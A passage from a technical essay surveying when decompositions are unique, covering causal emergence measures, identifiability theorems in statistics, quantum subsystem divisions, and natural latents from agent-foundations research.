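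Rosas and colleagues point out that this lattice can exaggerate the number of levels. If part of a system is pure noise, with each value unrelated to the last, that part is closed even though it computes nothing. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts as a separate level. To correct for this, they replace each level with its *ε-machine*, the smallest set of internal states that predicts the level's future as well as its whole past does. The ε-machine of pure noise has only one state, and two copies of a process have the same ε-machine. Levels with equivalent machines count as one.

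This correction helps in one of the cases where independence failed. If b is a fresh coin toss at every step, b and c are both pure noise, so both have the trivial one-state machine and only a has a non-trivial one. But with the original flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, a, b and c need three different machines, so all three remain.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, objects that closure only identifies which coarse-grainings are valid. A valid coarse-graining may add nothing to our understanding of what causes what, and merging everything into one state is always valid. He argues that we need a measure of causation to choose among the valid ones.

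### Effective information

Hoel and his co-authors proposed such a measure in 2013, in the first version of their theory of causal emergence. Imagine an experimenter who sets a system to each of its n states equally often and observes the next state. The *effective information*, or EI, is the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows:

EI = H(P̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(Pᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of next states after the experimenter chooses state i, and P̄ is the average of these distributions. EI is high when each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. The theory selects the coarse-graining with the highest EI. If its EI is higher than that of the full description, the difference is the amount of causal emergence.

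One of Hoel's examples has eight states. Seven of them each lead to any of those seven with equal probability, and the eighth always leads to itself. The EI of the full description is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits. If we merge the seven states into one, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves. EI rises to 1 bit, so the coarser description is better by this measure.

Klein and colleagues applied the measure to protein networks from more than 1,800 species. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), they generally found more causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. The review also notes that an analyst must choose a coarse-graining strategy before using the theory.

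The main objection concerns the experimenter's choices. In the full description, the experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight. In the merged description, the experimenter chooses it half the time. We can calculate the mutual information for both kinds of experiment at both levels:

| How the experimenter intervenes | Eight states | Two merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
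| Each of the two merged states equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The theory's gain comes from comparing the 0.54 in the first row with the 1 in the second. There is no gain within either row, because merging states cannot increase the mutual information if the interventions stay the same.

Eberhardt and Lee, in *Causal Emergence* (2022), object that this uniform distribution comes from the theory rather than the system. They also show that setting a system to a merged state can be ambiguous. If the states inside it have different effects, the result depends on how often each one is used. In the chain with blocks A and B, rapid movement within each block gave us a reason to weight its states equally, but Hoel's 2013 theory does so for any system. Eberhardt and Lee further show that finding the best coarse-graining and then looking two steps ahead can give a different result from doing these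 in the reverse order. The chosen level may therefore depend on how often the analyst takes measurements.

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, objects on different grounds that any intervention on a merged state is also an intervention on the detailed states beneath it, so the coarser level cannot have causal power that the detailed level lacks. He concludes that only the description changes when EI rises. He accepts that the coarser description can be more useful for prediction and explanation, and that the regularities it captures are objective, but he does not accept that the system contains more causation at that level.

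### Hoel's 2025 revision

Hoel defends the uniform distribution. If interventions on large-scale objects had to match a distribution over their smallest parts, we would have to weight a light switch and a bulb by the number of atoms in each before asking whether one controls the other. Scientists do not study causes in this way. But he agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on the assumption, and his revised score is meant to work without it:

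score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 − H/log₂ n, where H is the average entropy of the next state after each intervention. Specificity is the entropy of the next state when all interventions are pooled, divided by log₂ n. The score is therefore the old mutual information divided by log₂ n, the highest value that mutual information can take with n states.

Hoel uses a system with two groups of four states to show that the new score does not depend on changing the interventions between levels. Each state leads at random to any member of its own group. Choosing the eight states equally often also chooses the two groups equally often, so the interventions match. EI is 1 bit at both levels, so by that measure there is no emergence, but the new score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups.

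This answers the objection as stated but introduces another assumption. The information is the same at both levels, and the score rises only because log₂ n falls from 3 to 1. Similarly, if the experimenter in the earlier example chooses all eight states equally often at both levels, the information stays at 0.54 bits while the score rises from 0.18 to 0.54. A critic can accept the arithmetic and still ask why the same amount of information should count as more causation when there are fewer states. Hoel answers that determinism and specificity generalise sufficiency and necessity, which underlie more than a dozen measures of causation from several fields.

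Hoel also replies to Dewhurst's objection that only the description changes. He argues that a coarser level can be fully reducible to the detailed one and still contribute, because it reduces uncertainty about which causes have which effects. If each detailed state leads with certainty to a different next state, as in the four-step cycle, there is no uncertainty to reduce and no causal emergence. Hoel leaves open whether the uncertainty in scientific models is a feature of the world or only of our knowledge, so his reply does not fully answer the objection.

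Neither version guarantees a unique best description. In the system with two groups of four, the full description and the two-group description tie at an EI of 1 bit. The revised theory follows a path of successive mergers from the full description to the highest-scoring valid coarse-graining, and credits each level on the way with the gain it adds, rather than selecting a single level. If several endpoints tie, Hoel chooses the one that merges the least, but tied endpoints can have the same number of states. He then takes the longest path, and many paths may have that length. In the example, going from eight states to two groups takes six mergers, and their order can change how much credit each intermediate level receives. Hoel acknowledges that the theory assumes one chosen path and does not yet combine incompatible ones.

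The two versions also disagree about the original two-bit chain:

| Description | States | EI in bits (2013) | Revised score (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both bits | 4 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| a only | 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| b only | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| c only | 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The 2013 measure ranks the full four-state description highest, while the 2025 score ranks a highest, the bit that changes least often. Both rank c last, so they can separate descriptions that closure does not distinguish. But they rank levels of detail, not ways of dividing a level into modules. The pairs (a, b) and (a, c) describe the same four states and get the same score, although only a and b evolve independently.

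## Theorems from statistics and physics on when a decomposition is unique

In the two-bit chain, independence singled out the bits a and b, unless one of them flipped like a fair coin. Continuous data have a similar exception, and statisticians have proved exactly when it arises. They call a decomposition *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine it except for trivial changes, such as the order and scale of the parts.

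### Independent sources in a linear mixture

Two microphones record two people talking at once. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, so x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the voices and A the unknown weights. *Independent component analysis* estimates s from x alone by searching for combinations of the recordings that are statistically independent of each other.

The analyst can first remove any correlation between the coordinates and give them all the same variance. This leaves only a rotation undetermined. Whether independence also determines the rotation depends on the shape of the sources' distributions.

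If both sources are Gaussian, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so the cloud of data points is round. The coordinates along any two perpendicular axes are then independent, so the original axes can't be identified from any amount of data.

Now suppose each source is uniform between −1 and 1, so the points fill a square. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2, in which the square becomes a diamond. When u is 0, v can be anything between −1.41 and 1.41, but when u is 1.4, v must lie within about 0.01 of zero. The two coordinates are therefore dependent, although they are uncorrelated. The average of u²v² is 0.044, whereas independence would require 0.111. An analyst who tests for independence will reject u and v as the sources and accept s₁ and s₂.

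Pierre Comon proved the general result in 1994. If the sources are independent, the mixing is linear and invertible, and at most one source is Gaussian, then independence determines the sources up to order and scale. The proof uses a result from the 1950s by Darmois and Skitovich that if two weighted sums of independent sources are independent of each other, any source that appears in both must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one recovered component. A single Gaussian source cannot appear in two components either, because it would be the only source they shared and would make them correlated. Each component must then be a multiple of one source.

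Algorithms use the fact that a mixture of independent sources is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources are. Kurtosis is one measure of shape. It is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power, and it equals 3 for a Gaussian with mean zero. For the uniform sources it is 1.8 along the sides of the square and 2.4 along the diagonals, so an algorithm can search for the directions where it is furthest from 3. If the sources are nearly Gaussian, the theorem still holds, but the kurtosis is close to 3 in every direction, so the search needs a lot of data.

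Information about time can replace the assumption about shape. Suppose two Gaussian sources have equal variance, and their correlations with their own values one step earlier are 0.8 and 0.2. At any moment the cloud is round, but over time the sources behave like the linear variables that kept 80% and 20% of their values, and only the original axes separate them.

### Nonlinear mixtures

Comon's theorem depends on linear mixing as much as on non-Gaussian sources. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone barely constrains the sources if the mixing can be any smooth, invertible function. Their construction turns any two continuous measurements into independent variables.

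People's heights and weights are correlated, but they can be converted into two independent numbers. The first is a person's height percentile in the population, and the second is their weight percentile among people of the same height. These are independent because the second is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the first is, and together they still determine the person's height and weight. Starting with weight instead gives another pair with the same properties, weight percentile in the population and height percentile among people of the same weight. The data give no reason to prefer either pair as the true sources.

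The ambiguity remains even when the analyst starts with the true sources. The analyst can make each source Gaussian by stretching its scale, then rotate every point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The rotation leaves the density of the round cloud of points unchanged, so the new coordinates are independent, although each is a complicated mixture of both sources.

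Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner restored uniqueness in 2019 by adding an observed variable, such as the time segment in which each measurement was taken. The sources must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must change with it in sufficiently varied ways. A false set of coordinates may be independent in one segment but generally won't be independent in all of them.

### Matrices and three-way arrays

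Another approach is to require only that a small number of components add up to the data, without assuming that they are independent. Suppose a matrix X records the activity of many neurons at many moments. An analyst might write X = UVᵀ, where each column of U is a pattern across neurons and the matching column of V gives its strength over time. As with the hidden variables between two linear layers, we can insert any invertible matrix M and its inverse in the middle:

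UVᵀ = (UM)(M⁻¹Vᵀ)

so UM contains another set of patterns that fits the data exactly as well.

Recording several trials can remove this freedom if the patterns and their time courses stay the same and only their overall strengths differ between trials. The matrix for trial k is then Xₖ = UDₖVᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Dₖ holds the strengths in that trial.

In a small case with two neurons and two moments, let the first trial be X₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. One explanation is that the first neuron is active at the first moment and the second neuron at the second. Another uses the diagonal patterns s = (1, 1)/√2 and d = (1, −1)/√2, because ssᵀ + ddᵀ gives the same matrix. In the second trial the first pattern doubles in strength, so X₂ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. Written in the diagonal patterns, this is

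X₂ = 1.5ssᵀ + 1.5ddᵀ + 0.5sdᵀ + 0.5dsᵀ

The last two terms combine the pattern of one component with the time course of the other. The model doesn't allow such terms, so only the original explanation fits it.

When the matrices are invertible, X₂X₁⁻¹ = U(D₂D₁⁻¹)U⁻¹, so the patterns are the eigenvectors of X₂X₁⁻¹. They are unique if each pattern changes in strength by a different factor. If both patterns had doubled in strength, X₂ would equal 2X₁ and the second trial would add no information.

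Joseph Kruskal gave a more general condition in 1977. Write the three-way array as a sum of R components, with the patterns, time courses and strengths in the columns of three matrices U, V and W. The *k-rank* of a matrix is the largest number k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. The decomposition is unique up to order and scale if

k(U) + k(V) + k(W) ≥ 2R + 2

In the example, R is 2 and each k-rank is 2, so the sum is 6, which just meets the condition. If both patterns double, the columns of W are parallel, so the k-rank of W falls to 1 and the sum falls to 5, which is too small. The number of components can exceed the length of every side of the array. For example, a 4 × 4 × 4 array can satisfy the condition with five components, since 4 + 4 + 4 = 2 × 5 + 2.

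The decomposition relies on the assumption that each component keeps its shape. If a neural pattern shifts in time from one trial to the next, the decomposition may still be unique for the array but describe the neurons badly.

### Sparse codes with more elements than dimensions

A decomposition of ordinary vectors can also be unique when components outnumber dimensions, provided that only a few components are active at once. For example, points in the two-dimensional plane can be described with three elements, the axes e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1) and the diagonal s = (1, 1)/√2. The point (2, 2) equals 2e₁ + 2e₂, but it also equals 2.83s. No other single element gives this point, so its sparsest code, the one with the fewest elements, is unique. The point (3, 1) has three sparsest codes, each using two elements: 3e₁ + e₂, 2e₁ + 1.41s, and 4.24s − 2e₂.

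The general condition depends on the *spark* of the set of elements, which is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. David Donoho and Michael Elad showed in 2003 that a code is the unique sparsest one if it uses fewer elements than half the spark. If two codes with at most k active elements give the same vector, their difference is a code for zero with at most 2k active elements. When 2k is less than the spark, all the coefficients in that difference must be zero, so the two codes are identical. In the plane the spark is 3, so the guarantee covers codes with one active element but not codes with two.

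The spark is hard to compute for a large set, but the overlap between elements gives a bound on it. If every element has length 1 and the inner product of any two is at most μ in absolute value, the guarantee covers codes with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active elements. For μ = 0.1, the limit is five active elements.

These results assume that the analyst already knows the elements. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved in 2006 that the data can also determine the elements, up to order and scale, if every code is sparse enough and there are enough examples of every combination of active elements. For 50 elements with three active at a time, their proof requires at least four examples of each of 19,600 combinations. It shows that only one set of elements fits the data, but gives no practical way to find that set. The difficulty of finding the elements also affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers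 use to look for such elements in neural networks.

### Entanglement depends on the division

In quantum physics, the same problem is how to divide a whole into subsystems. A *qubit* is a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1. The state of two qubits is a list of four numbers, called amplitudes, for the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. The qubits are unentangled if this list is the product of a separate list for each qubit, which happens exactly when

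c₀₀c₁₁ = c₀₁c₁₀

The state with amplitudes (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) fails this test, because the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0. It is one of the four *Bell states*. If measuring one qubit gives 0, measuring the other also gives 0.

Zanardi, Lidar and Lloyd, in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced*, point out that another division removes this entanglement. The four Bell states are (00 + 11)/√2, (00 − 11)/√2, (01 + 10)/√2 and (01 − 10)/√2. Two labels identify each state: whether the bits match or differ, and whether the sign is plus or minus. If we treat these labels as the two qubits, the first Bell state becomes "match, plus". Its amplitudes are then (1, 0, 0, 0), and it passes the test. The match-or-differ label is the XOR of the original bits, but the sign label has no counterpart in ordinary bits.

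The change of division also creates entanglement. Suppose the first original qubit is an equal combination of 0 and 1 and the second is 0, which is an unentangled state. In the new labels its amplitudes are ½, ½, ½ and −½, so one product is −¼ and the other is ¼. (Zanardi and colleagues give the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 as their examples, but these are unentangled in both divisions. The state 00, for instance, is a combination of "match, plus" and "match, minus", so its first label is definite.)

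Liu and Sun prove in *On the relative quantum entanglement with respect to tensor product structure* that any state can be made unentangled in this way if the number of dimensions is not prime. A system with a prime number of dimensions, like a set with a prime number of states, cannot be divided.

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that a division gets physical meaning only from what an experimenter can measure and control. In their account, groups of available operations define a division into subsystems if they meet three conditions. The experimenter must be able to control each group. Operations from different groups must commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, so that the experimenter can act on one part without affecting the others. The groups together must also generate every possible operation on the system.

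An experimenter who can act on each electron separately will divide a pair of electron spins into two electrons. In some designs for quantum computers, it is easier to control the interaction between electrons than to control either one alone, which favours a different division. Turning interactions on and off can change the division during an experiment. Two laboratories with different equipment may divide the same system differently without either being wrong. An experimenter who can perform every operation, with no grouping among them, has no reason to prefer any division, so greater control does not necessarily help to single one out.

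### Local interactions and the energy levels

A division might instead come from the system's own dynamics. The *Hamiltonian* is the matrix that determines how a quantum state changes over time. A change of basis alters its entries but not its eigenvalues, which are the system's energy levels. If no basis is specified, the list of energy levels fully describes the Hamiltonian.

Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether this list is enough to recover the subsystems. They looked for a division in which the Hamiltonian is *local*, meaning that only small groups of subsystems interact directly. Locality can distinguish between descriptions that are otherwise equivalent. For example, four particles that move along a line and interact only on contact can also be described as two particles moving in a plane, but then the interactions act at a distance.

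For most Hamiltonians no local division exists. If there are n subsystems with d dimensions each, and at most k of them interact at a time, the number of adjustable parameters is

Σ C(n, j)(d² − 1)ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j subsystems from n. Ten qubits that interact in pairs have 1 + 30 + 405 = 436 parameters, but 1,024 energy levels. The spectra of such Hamiltonians fill only a thin slice of the space of possible spectra, and a random spectrum almost certainly lies outside it. With 20 qubits the imbalance grows to 1,771 parameters and more than a million levels.

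The same count suggests that a Hamiltonian with one local division will rarely have a second. A different local Hamiltonian would have to match all 1,024 levels with only 436 adjustable parameters. But the count does not prove that the division is unique. Transposing a Hamiltonian, for example, always preserves both its energy levels and its locality. Cotler and colleagues treat this change as trivial, but nontrivial ones could exist in principle.

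They therefore proved two theorems that extend a result from one Hamiltonian to almost every Hamiltonian in a class, such as all pairwise Hamiltonians on ten qubits. The first uses the fact that a polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere. They construct polynomials to test whether a Hamiltonian has alternative local divisions arbitrarily close to the given one. If one example has no such nearby alternatives, almost every Hamiltonian in the class has none, and its total number of alternatives is finite. The second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, almost every Hamiltonian in the class has the same number of alternatives, once non-physical complex solutions are included. One example with no alternatives, including complex ones, would then establish uniqueness for almost every Hamiltonian in the class.

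The examples came from numerical calculations. A random pairwise Hamiltonian on ten qubits met the first condition, which shows that almost all such Hamiltonians have at most finitely many local divisions. The stronger result covers only short chains in which every qubit interacts with its neighbours in the same way. The researchers generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians of this kind and searched for others with the same energy levels. Every search ended at the original Hamiltonian or a trivial variant. They describe this result as probabilistically verified, but they give the chain's length as six qubits in the main claim and as seven and ten elsewhere. Uniqueness for larger systems remains a conjecture.

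"Almost all" also allows exceptions, and some are well known in physics. The *Ising model* is a chain of spins, each pointing up or down. One term in its Hamiltonian depends on whether neighbouring spins match, and another flips single spins. We can instead describe the chain by the gaps between spins, writing 0 where neighbours match and 1 where they differ. The spins 00110 have the gaps 0101. Flipping the middle spin gives 00010, which has the gaps 0011, so the second and third gaps have both changed.

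In this description, the matching term involves only one gap, while the spin flip acts on two neighbouring gaps. The two terms have exchanged roles, and the Hamiltonian is local in both descriptions apart from small differences at the ends of the chain. Physicists call such a pair a *duality*. Neither set of variables is a regrouping of the other, because flipping one gap without changing the others requires flipping every spin on one side of it. In this case locality narrows the choice to a few divisions but does not pick out a single one.

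### The most nearly classical division

In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) instead look for a way to divide the world into a system and its environment so that the system behaves as much like a classical object as possible. For this, some states of the system must remain almost unentangled with the environment, and a quantity such as position must stay sharply defined while it follows a nearly classical path.

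They measure the first by the growth of entanglement. If the interaction has the simple form λA⊗B, where A acts on the system, B acts on the environment and λ is the strength, a measure of entanglement that starts at zero grows at first as

S ≈ 2λ²t² × Var(A) × Var(B)

Here t is time and Var is the variance of a quantity in the starting state. The growth is slow when the interaction is weak, but also when A has an almost definite value. The system's internal dynamics do not affect S at this stage, but they can spread out the position. Carroll and Singh therefore calculate a second entropy for this spread. For each possible division, they take the faster-growing of the two entropies, then choose the division in which it grows most slowly.

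Their method requires the sizes of the system and environment in advance. They also argue that most Hamiltonians have no nearly classical division, because the many terms in the interaction would have to cancel or combine in special ways. Some division will still have the lowest score, so an analyst must also check that this division is nearly classical.

*Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (Loizeau and Sels, 2024) simplifies the problem by minimising only the interaction strength. If two parts do not interact, every energy level of the whole is the sum of one level from each part. For example, two non-interacting qubits with levels {0, 1} and {0, 2} together have the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. No pair of non-interacting qubits has the levels 0, 1, 2 and 4, because the highest and lowest levels would have to add up to the same total as the middle two.

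Even when a system splits into parts that do not interact, the split need not be unique. A six-dimensional quantum system with energy levels 0 to 5 can be divided into a two-dimensional part with levels {0, 1} and a three-dimensional part with levels {0, 2, 4}, or into parts with levels {0, 3} and {0, 1, 2}. In both cases, adding one level from each part gives every level from 0 to 5 exactly once.

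The Gaussian exception also applies here. The energy levels of a system with many independent parts are sums of the parts' levels, so their distribution approaches a Gaussian. A Gaussian can be split into any number of smaller Gaussians in any proportions, so an exactly Gaussian spectrum has no preferred parts. Loizeau and Sels suggest that the information about the parts lies in small deviations from this shape. For N identical qubits that do not interact, the kurtosis of the energy levels is 3 − 2/N, which is 2.98 for 100 qubits, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. In principle, an analyst could estimate the number of parts from this deviation.

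Loizeau and Sels's numerical results weaken the case for uniqueness. They took the spectra of large random matrices and, for each, looked for the two lists of energy levels whose sums best matched it. The error fell exponentially as the number of qubits grew. In earlier work they had found that Hamiltonians with only pairwise interactions could reproduce such spectra with similar precision. Random Hamiltonians therefore have no exactly local division but may have extremely good approximate ones. Cotler and colleagues' theorems concern exact locality, whereas real measurements have limited precision. Loizeau and Sels leave open whether the best approximate division is unique.

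### What an isolated system leaves open

All these methods assume that we know which changes of variables to allow. Schumacher and Westmoreland (2022) show in *Interpretation of quantum theory* what happens if we allow all of them, including changes that vary with time. They criticize the many-worlds interpretation, which describes the whole universe as one quantum state that always follows the same smooth law. Bryce DeWitt claimed that this interpretation could be derived from the theory's mathematics alone, without an outside observer.

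Imagine a complicated universe that contains observers and instruments, and a simple one that consists of three coupled oscillators. Give them the same number of dimensions and the same starting state ψ₀. Let U(t) be the operation that evolves the complicated universe up to time t, and V(t) the one that evolves the simple universe. For any variable B of the oscillators, such as a position, define a new variable for the complicated universe:

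B̃(t) = U V† B V U†

The dagger marks the reverse of an operation. The average value of B̃ in the complicated universe at time t is

⟨ψ₀| U† (U V† B V U†) U |ψ₀⟩ = ⟨ψ₀| V† B V |ψ₀⟩

because each U cancels with its reverse. The right-hand side is the average value of B in the simple universe. In these variables, the universe with observers behaves exactly like three oscillators.

Each set of variables has a definition that changes with time when written in terms of the other, so the time dependence of B̃ is not a reason to call it artificial. Schumacher and Westmoreland compare this symmetry to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour words "grue" and "bleen". Instruments inside the universe cannot show which variables are the right ones, because the change of variables applies to the instruments too.

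The four-step cycle gives a simple version of the argument. No fixed pair of bits can split it. But if the labels also move forward by one state at each step, the system's label never changes, and the cycle becomes the rule that does nothing, which every pair of bits splits.

Schumacher and Westmoreland prove a theorem about theories whose laws are reversible and in which any state could evolve into any other under some allowed dynamics. If every change of variables that preserves such a theory's set of states and set of possible dynamics counts as a mere redescription, then no statement whose truth is unaffected by redescription can be true of some cases and false of others. The theorem applies to both classical and quantum mechanics. Their card example shows how restricting the dynamics allows such statements. If any shuffle of a deck is possible, every difference between arrangements can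 be removed by redescription. If the deck consists of two halves and cards never move between them, redescription cannot change whether the statement "All of the jacks are in the same half-deck" is true.

The result is strongest when time-dependent changes of variables are allowed. If we forbid them, we can still make meaningful statements about how a state relates to its dynamics, such as that the state never changes. The energy levels also stay the same under the changes that remain, so the theorems of Cotler and colleagues are unaffected. Schumacher and Westmoreland reply that forbidding time-dependent changes requires a way to identify the same state at different times, which an isolated system does not provide. They think an outside observer has to supply it. The philosopher David Wallace instead treats the division into subsystems as part of the definition of the system. Schumacher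 and Westmoreland accept that this restores meaning, but say it does so only by abandoning DeWitt's claim.

Ovidiu Stoica made a related objection in 2021 that doesn't require time-dependent variables. Suppose two qubits do not interact, and the states 00, 01, 10 and 11 have energy levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reversing the sign of the vector labelled 11 gives a new division into two qubits. The energy levels stay the same, so the Hamiltonian looks exactly the same in the new division. But a state whose four amplitudes were all ½ now has amplitudes ½, ½, ½ and −½, so it was unentangled in the old division and is entangled in the new one.

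The Hamiltonian therefore fixes the form of the interactions but not the parts. Cotler and colleagues count these two divisions as equivalent because they ask only about the Hamiltonian. We could also use the state and choose the division in which it is unentangled. Stoica's argument then applies to the passage of time. Evolution changes the state but not the Hamiltonian, so a rule that uses only these two changes the division along with the state. The relation between state and division never changes, and nothing appears to happen. Applying the rule at only one moment avoids this, but we would then have to choose that moment.

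Fields (2018), in *Decompositional equivalence*, goes further and proposes as a physical principle that no division of the universe is preferred. He argues that drawing a boundary around part of a fluid does not affect how the fluid flows, and that science depends on boundaries having no such effect. The example supports the claim that boundaries do not alter the dynamics, but it does not show that all boundaries are equally useful for describing them.

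### The assumption behind each result

In both statistics and physics, a decomposition is unique because of an assumption added to the data or the dynamics. An analyst can often check whether a system satisfies the assumption, for example by testing recovered sources for independence or by looking for a local division. But these checks cannot show that independence or locality is the right criterion for choosing a decomposition.

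| Problem | Added assumption | Where uniqueness can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian | two or more Gaussian sources |
| Nonlinear mixture | an observed variable that changes the sources' distributions | independence alone |
| Three-way array | components keep their shape and vary separately in strength | strengths that change in proportion |
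| More elements than dimensions | few elements active at once | too many active elements |
| Quantum system in a laboratory | a particular set of controllable operations | different equipment |
| Quantum system with known energy levels | only small groups of subsystems interact | dualities, approximate locality |
| Quantum system and environment | slow entanglement and predictable motion, with sizes fixed in advance | ties, or no nearly classical division |

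## Agreement between observers: proposals from agent foundations

We would have strong reason to call a division correct if observers with different preferences all had to arrive at it. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical theories of how agents represent the world, have tried to work out when observers must agree in this way. Much of their work concerns *latent variables* (latents), quantities that an observer infers to explain why measurements are related. The temperature of a gas is a latent for someone who sees only moving particles.

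### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who see the same data in two chunks, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about the data but may explain them with different latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers? The answer uses two conditions:

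- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both. We get nearly the same reading from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know the temperature, knowing about the particles in one chunk gives us almost no further information about the particles in a distant one.

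The main theorem states that a latent that mediates always determines a latent that is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent B mediates and Alice's latent A is redundant. The exact version has a short proof:

1. By redundancy, A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix the value of B. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. These are the same variable, A, so A is independent of itself. If A took some value with probability p, independence would require p = p², so p must be 0 or 1.
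4. Each value of B therefore allows only one value of A, which makes A a function of B.

If both observers use natural latents, each observer's latent is a function of the other's, so the latents differ only in how they label the same information.

Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁ there is nothing left for X₂ to tell us about it. He could equally use X₂. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers every choice Bob might make, her latent must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is what redundancy means. (She still needs mediation, because a constant is a function of everything but explains nothing.)

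Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* recasts the theorem in terms of entropy, which makes it easier to keep track of errors. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once we know B, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about A that either chunk leaves. Then

H(A | B) = I(A; X₁ | B) + H(A | B, X₁)

The last term is at most ε_red. The term before it is at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₁ can provide information about A only through information it shares with X₂ or through the part of A that X₂ does not determine. Alice's latent therefore has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty once we know Bob's. The bound assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, so it does not cover small disagreements.

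Wentworth and Lorell apply the bound to two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates between the batches. The median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails was more common, is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about the median, once the bias is known, to 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the limit falls to 0.058 bits. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

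Many related chunks have no exact natural latent. Suppose each chunk is a single bit and the two bits match 90% of the time. All four combinations occur, so any function of the first bit that always equals a function of the second must be constant. A constant does not explain why the bits usually match. An exact natural latent exists only if the chunks share something that we can read from either one and are otherwise independent.

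### Regrouping the data

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to split the data into X₁ and X₂, which Wentworth and Lorell state as an explicit assumption. A small example shows why this assumption matters. Let s, u and v be independent coin flips. X₁ contains s and u, and X₂ contains a second copy of s and v. The bit s is a natural latent because we can read it from either X₁ or X₂, and they share nothing else.

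Another division of the same four bits, with the same probabilities, puts both copies of s in one chunk and u and v in the other. These chunks are independent, so only a constant can be redundant between them, and s is no longer a latent. Bob can explain the relation between them without a latent, so nothing in his model has to correspond to s.

A change of variables can go further and produce a different latent. Leave the first chunk alone, and in the second replace the copy of s with

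t = (first copy of s) XOR (second copy of s) XOR u

This loses no information, because XORing t with the first copy of s and with u recovers the bit that t replaced. But the two copies of s cancel, so t always equals u.

| First chunk | Second chunk | Shared information | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, u | s, v | 1 bit | s |
| s, s | u, v | 0 bits | only a constant |
| s, u | t, v | 1 bit | u |

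The guarantee still holds after a change of variables within a chunk, because relabelling the chunk's states does not change what we can read from it. The guarantee may not hold after a change of variables that mixes chunks.

Wentworth and Lorell discussed regrouping in an earlier introduction to the theory, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024). They agree that a natural latent may exist over some chunks and not others. Three flips of a biased coin have none, since a single flip gives too little information about the bias, but if 1,000 flips are divided into two sets of 500, the bias is an approximate natural latent over the two sets. They argue, however, that in practice many ways of choosing chunks give nearly the same latent, provided that the chunks are large and far enough apart to avoid local interactions. Energy is a latent for almost any pair of distant chunks of a gas, and a magnet's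 overall direction is one for almost any pair of distant regions. Wentworth makes a similar claim in slides on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same concepts. He presents it as an empirical finding that we can choose chunks of the world so that a short summary of a chunk captures what is relevant to things far away.

Redundancy across many chunks solves the regrouping problem in the example. If the data contain n copies of s and we assign each bit to one of two chunks at random, all the copies land in the same chunk with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. This is 1/2 for two copies and 1/512 for ten. With that many copies, observers who split the data differently will nearly always find the same latent.

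It does not solve the problem of recoding. If we arrange the ten copies in a row and replace each one except the first with its XOR with its neighbour, the nine new bits are all 0, only one copy of s remains, and no grouping has s as a latent. Requiring variables to be local in space would rule out XORs between distant bits, but this change combines only neighbours, like the change from spins to gaps in the Ising model. In a chain of 100 spins where the first is a coin flip and each gap is independently 1 with probability 0.0001, all the spins point the same way 99% of the time. An observer who measures spins will therefore find the common direction in any two distant chunks. An observer who records the first spin and the 99 gaps has the same information in variables that are all independent, and needs no latent.

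The introduction treats the choice of which properties, or axes, to measure as a separate free choice. It argues that any typical variety of properties will do, because a cluster such as "dogs" appears whether we sort animals by genome, fur or bark. This is plausible for dogs, but the argument concerns the properties that people normally measure. The gaps show that an equally complete and nearly local list of properties can give a different answer.

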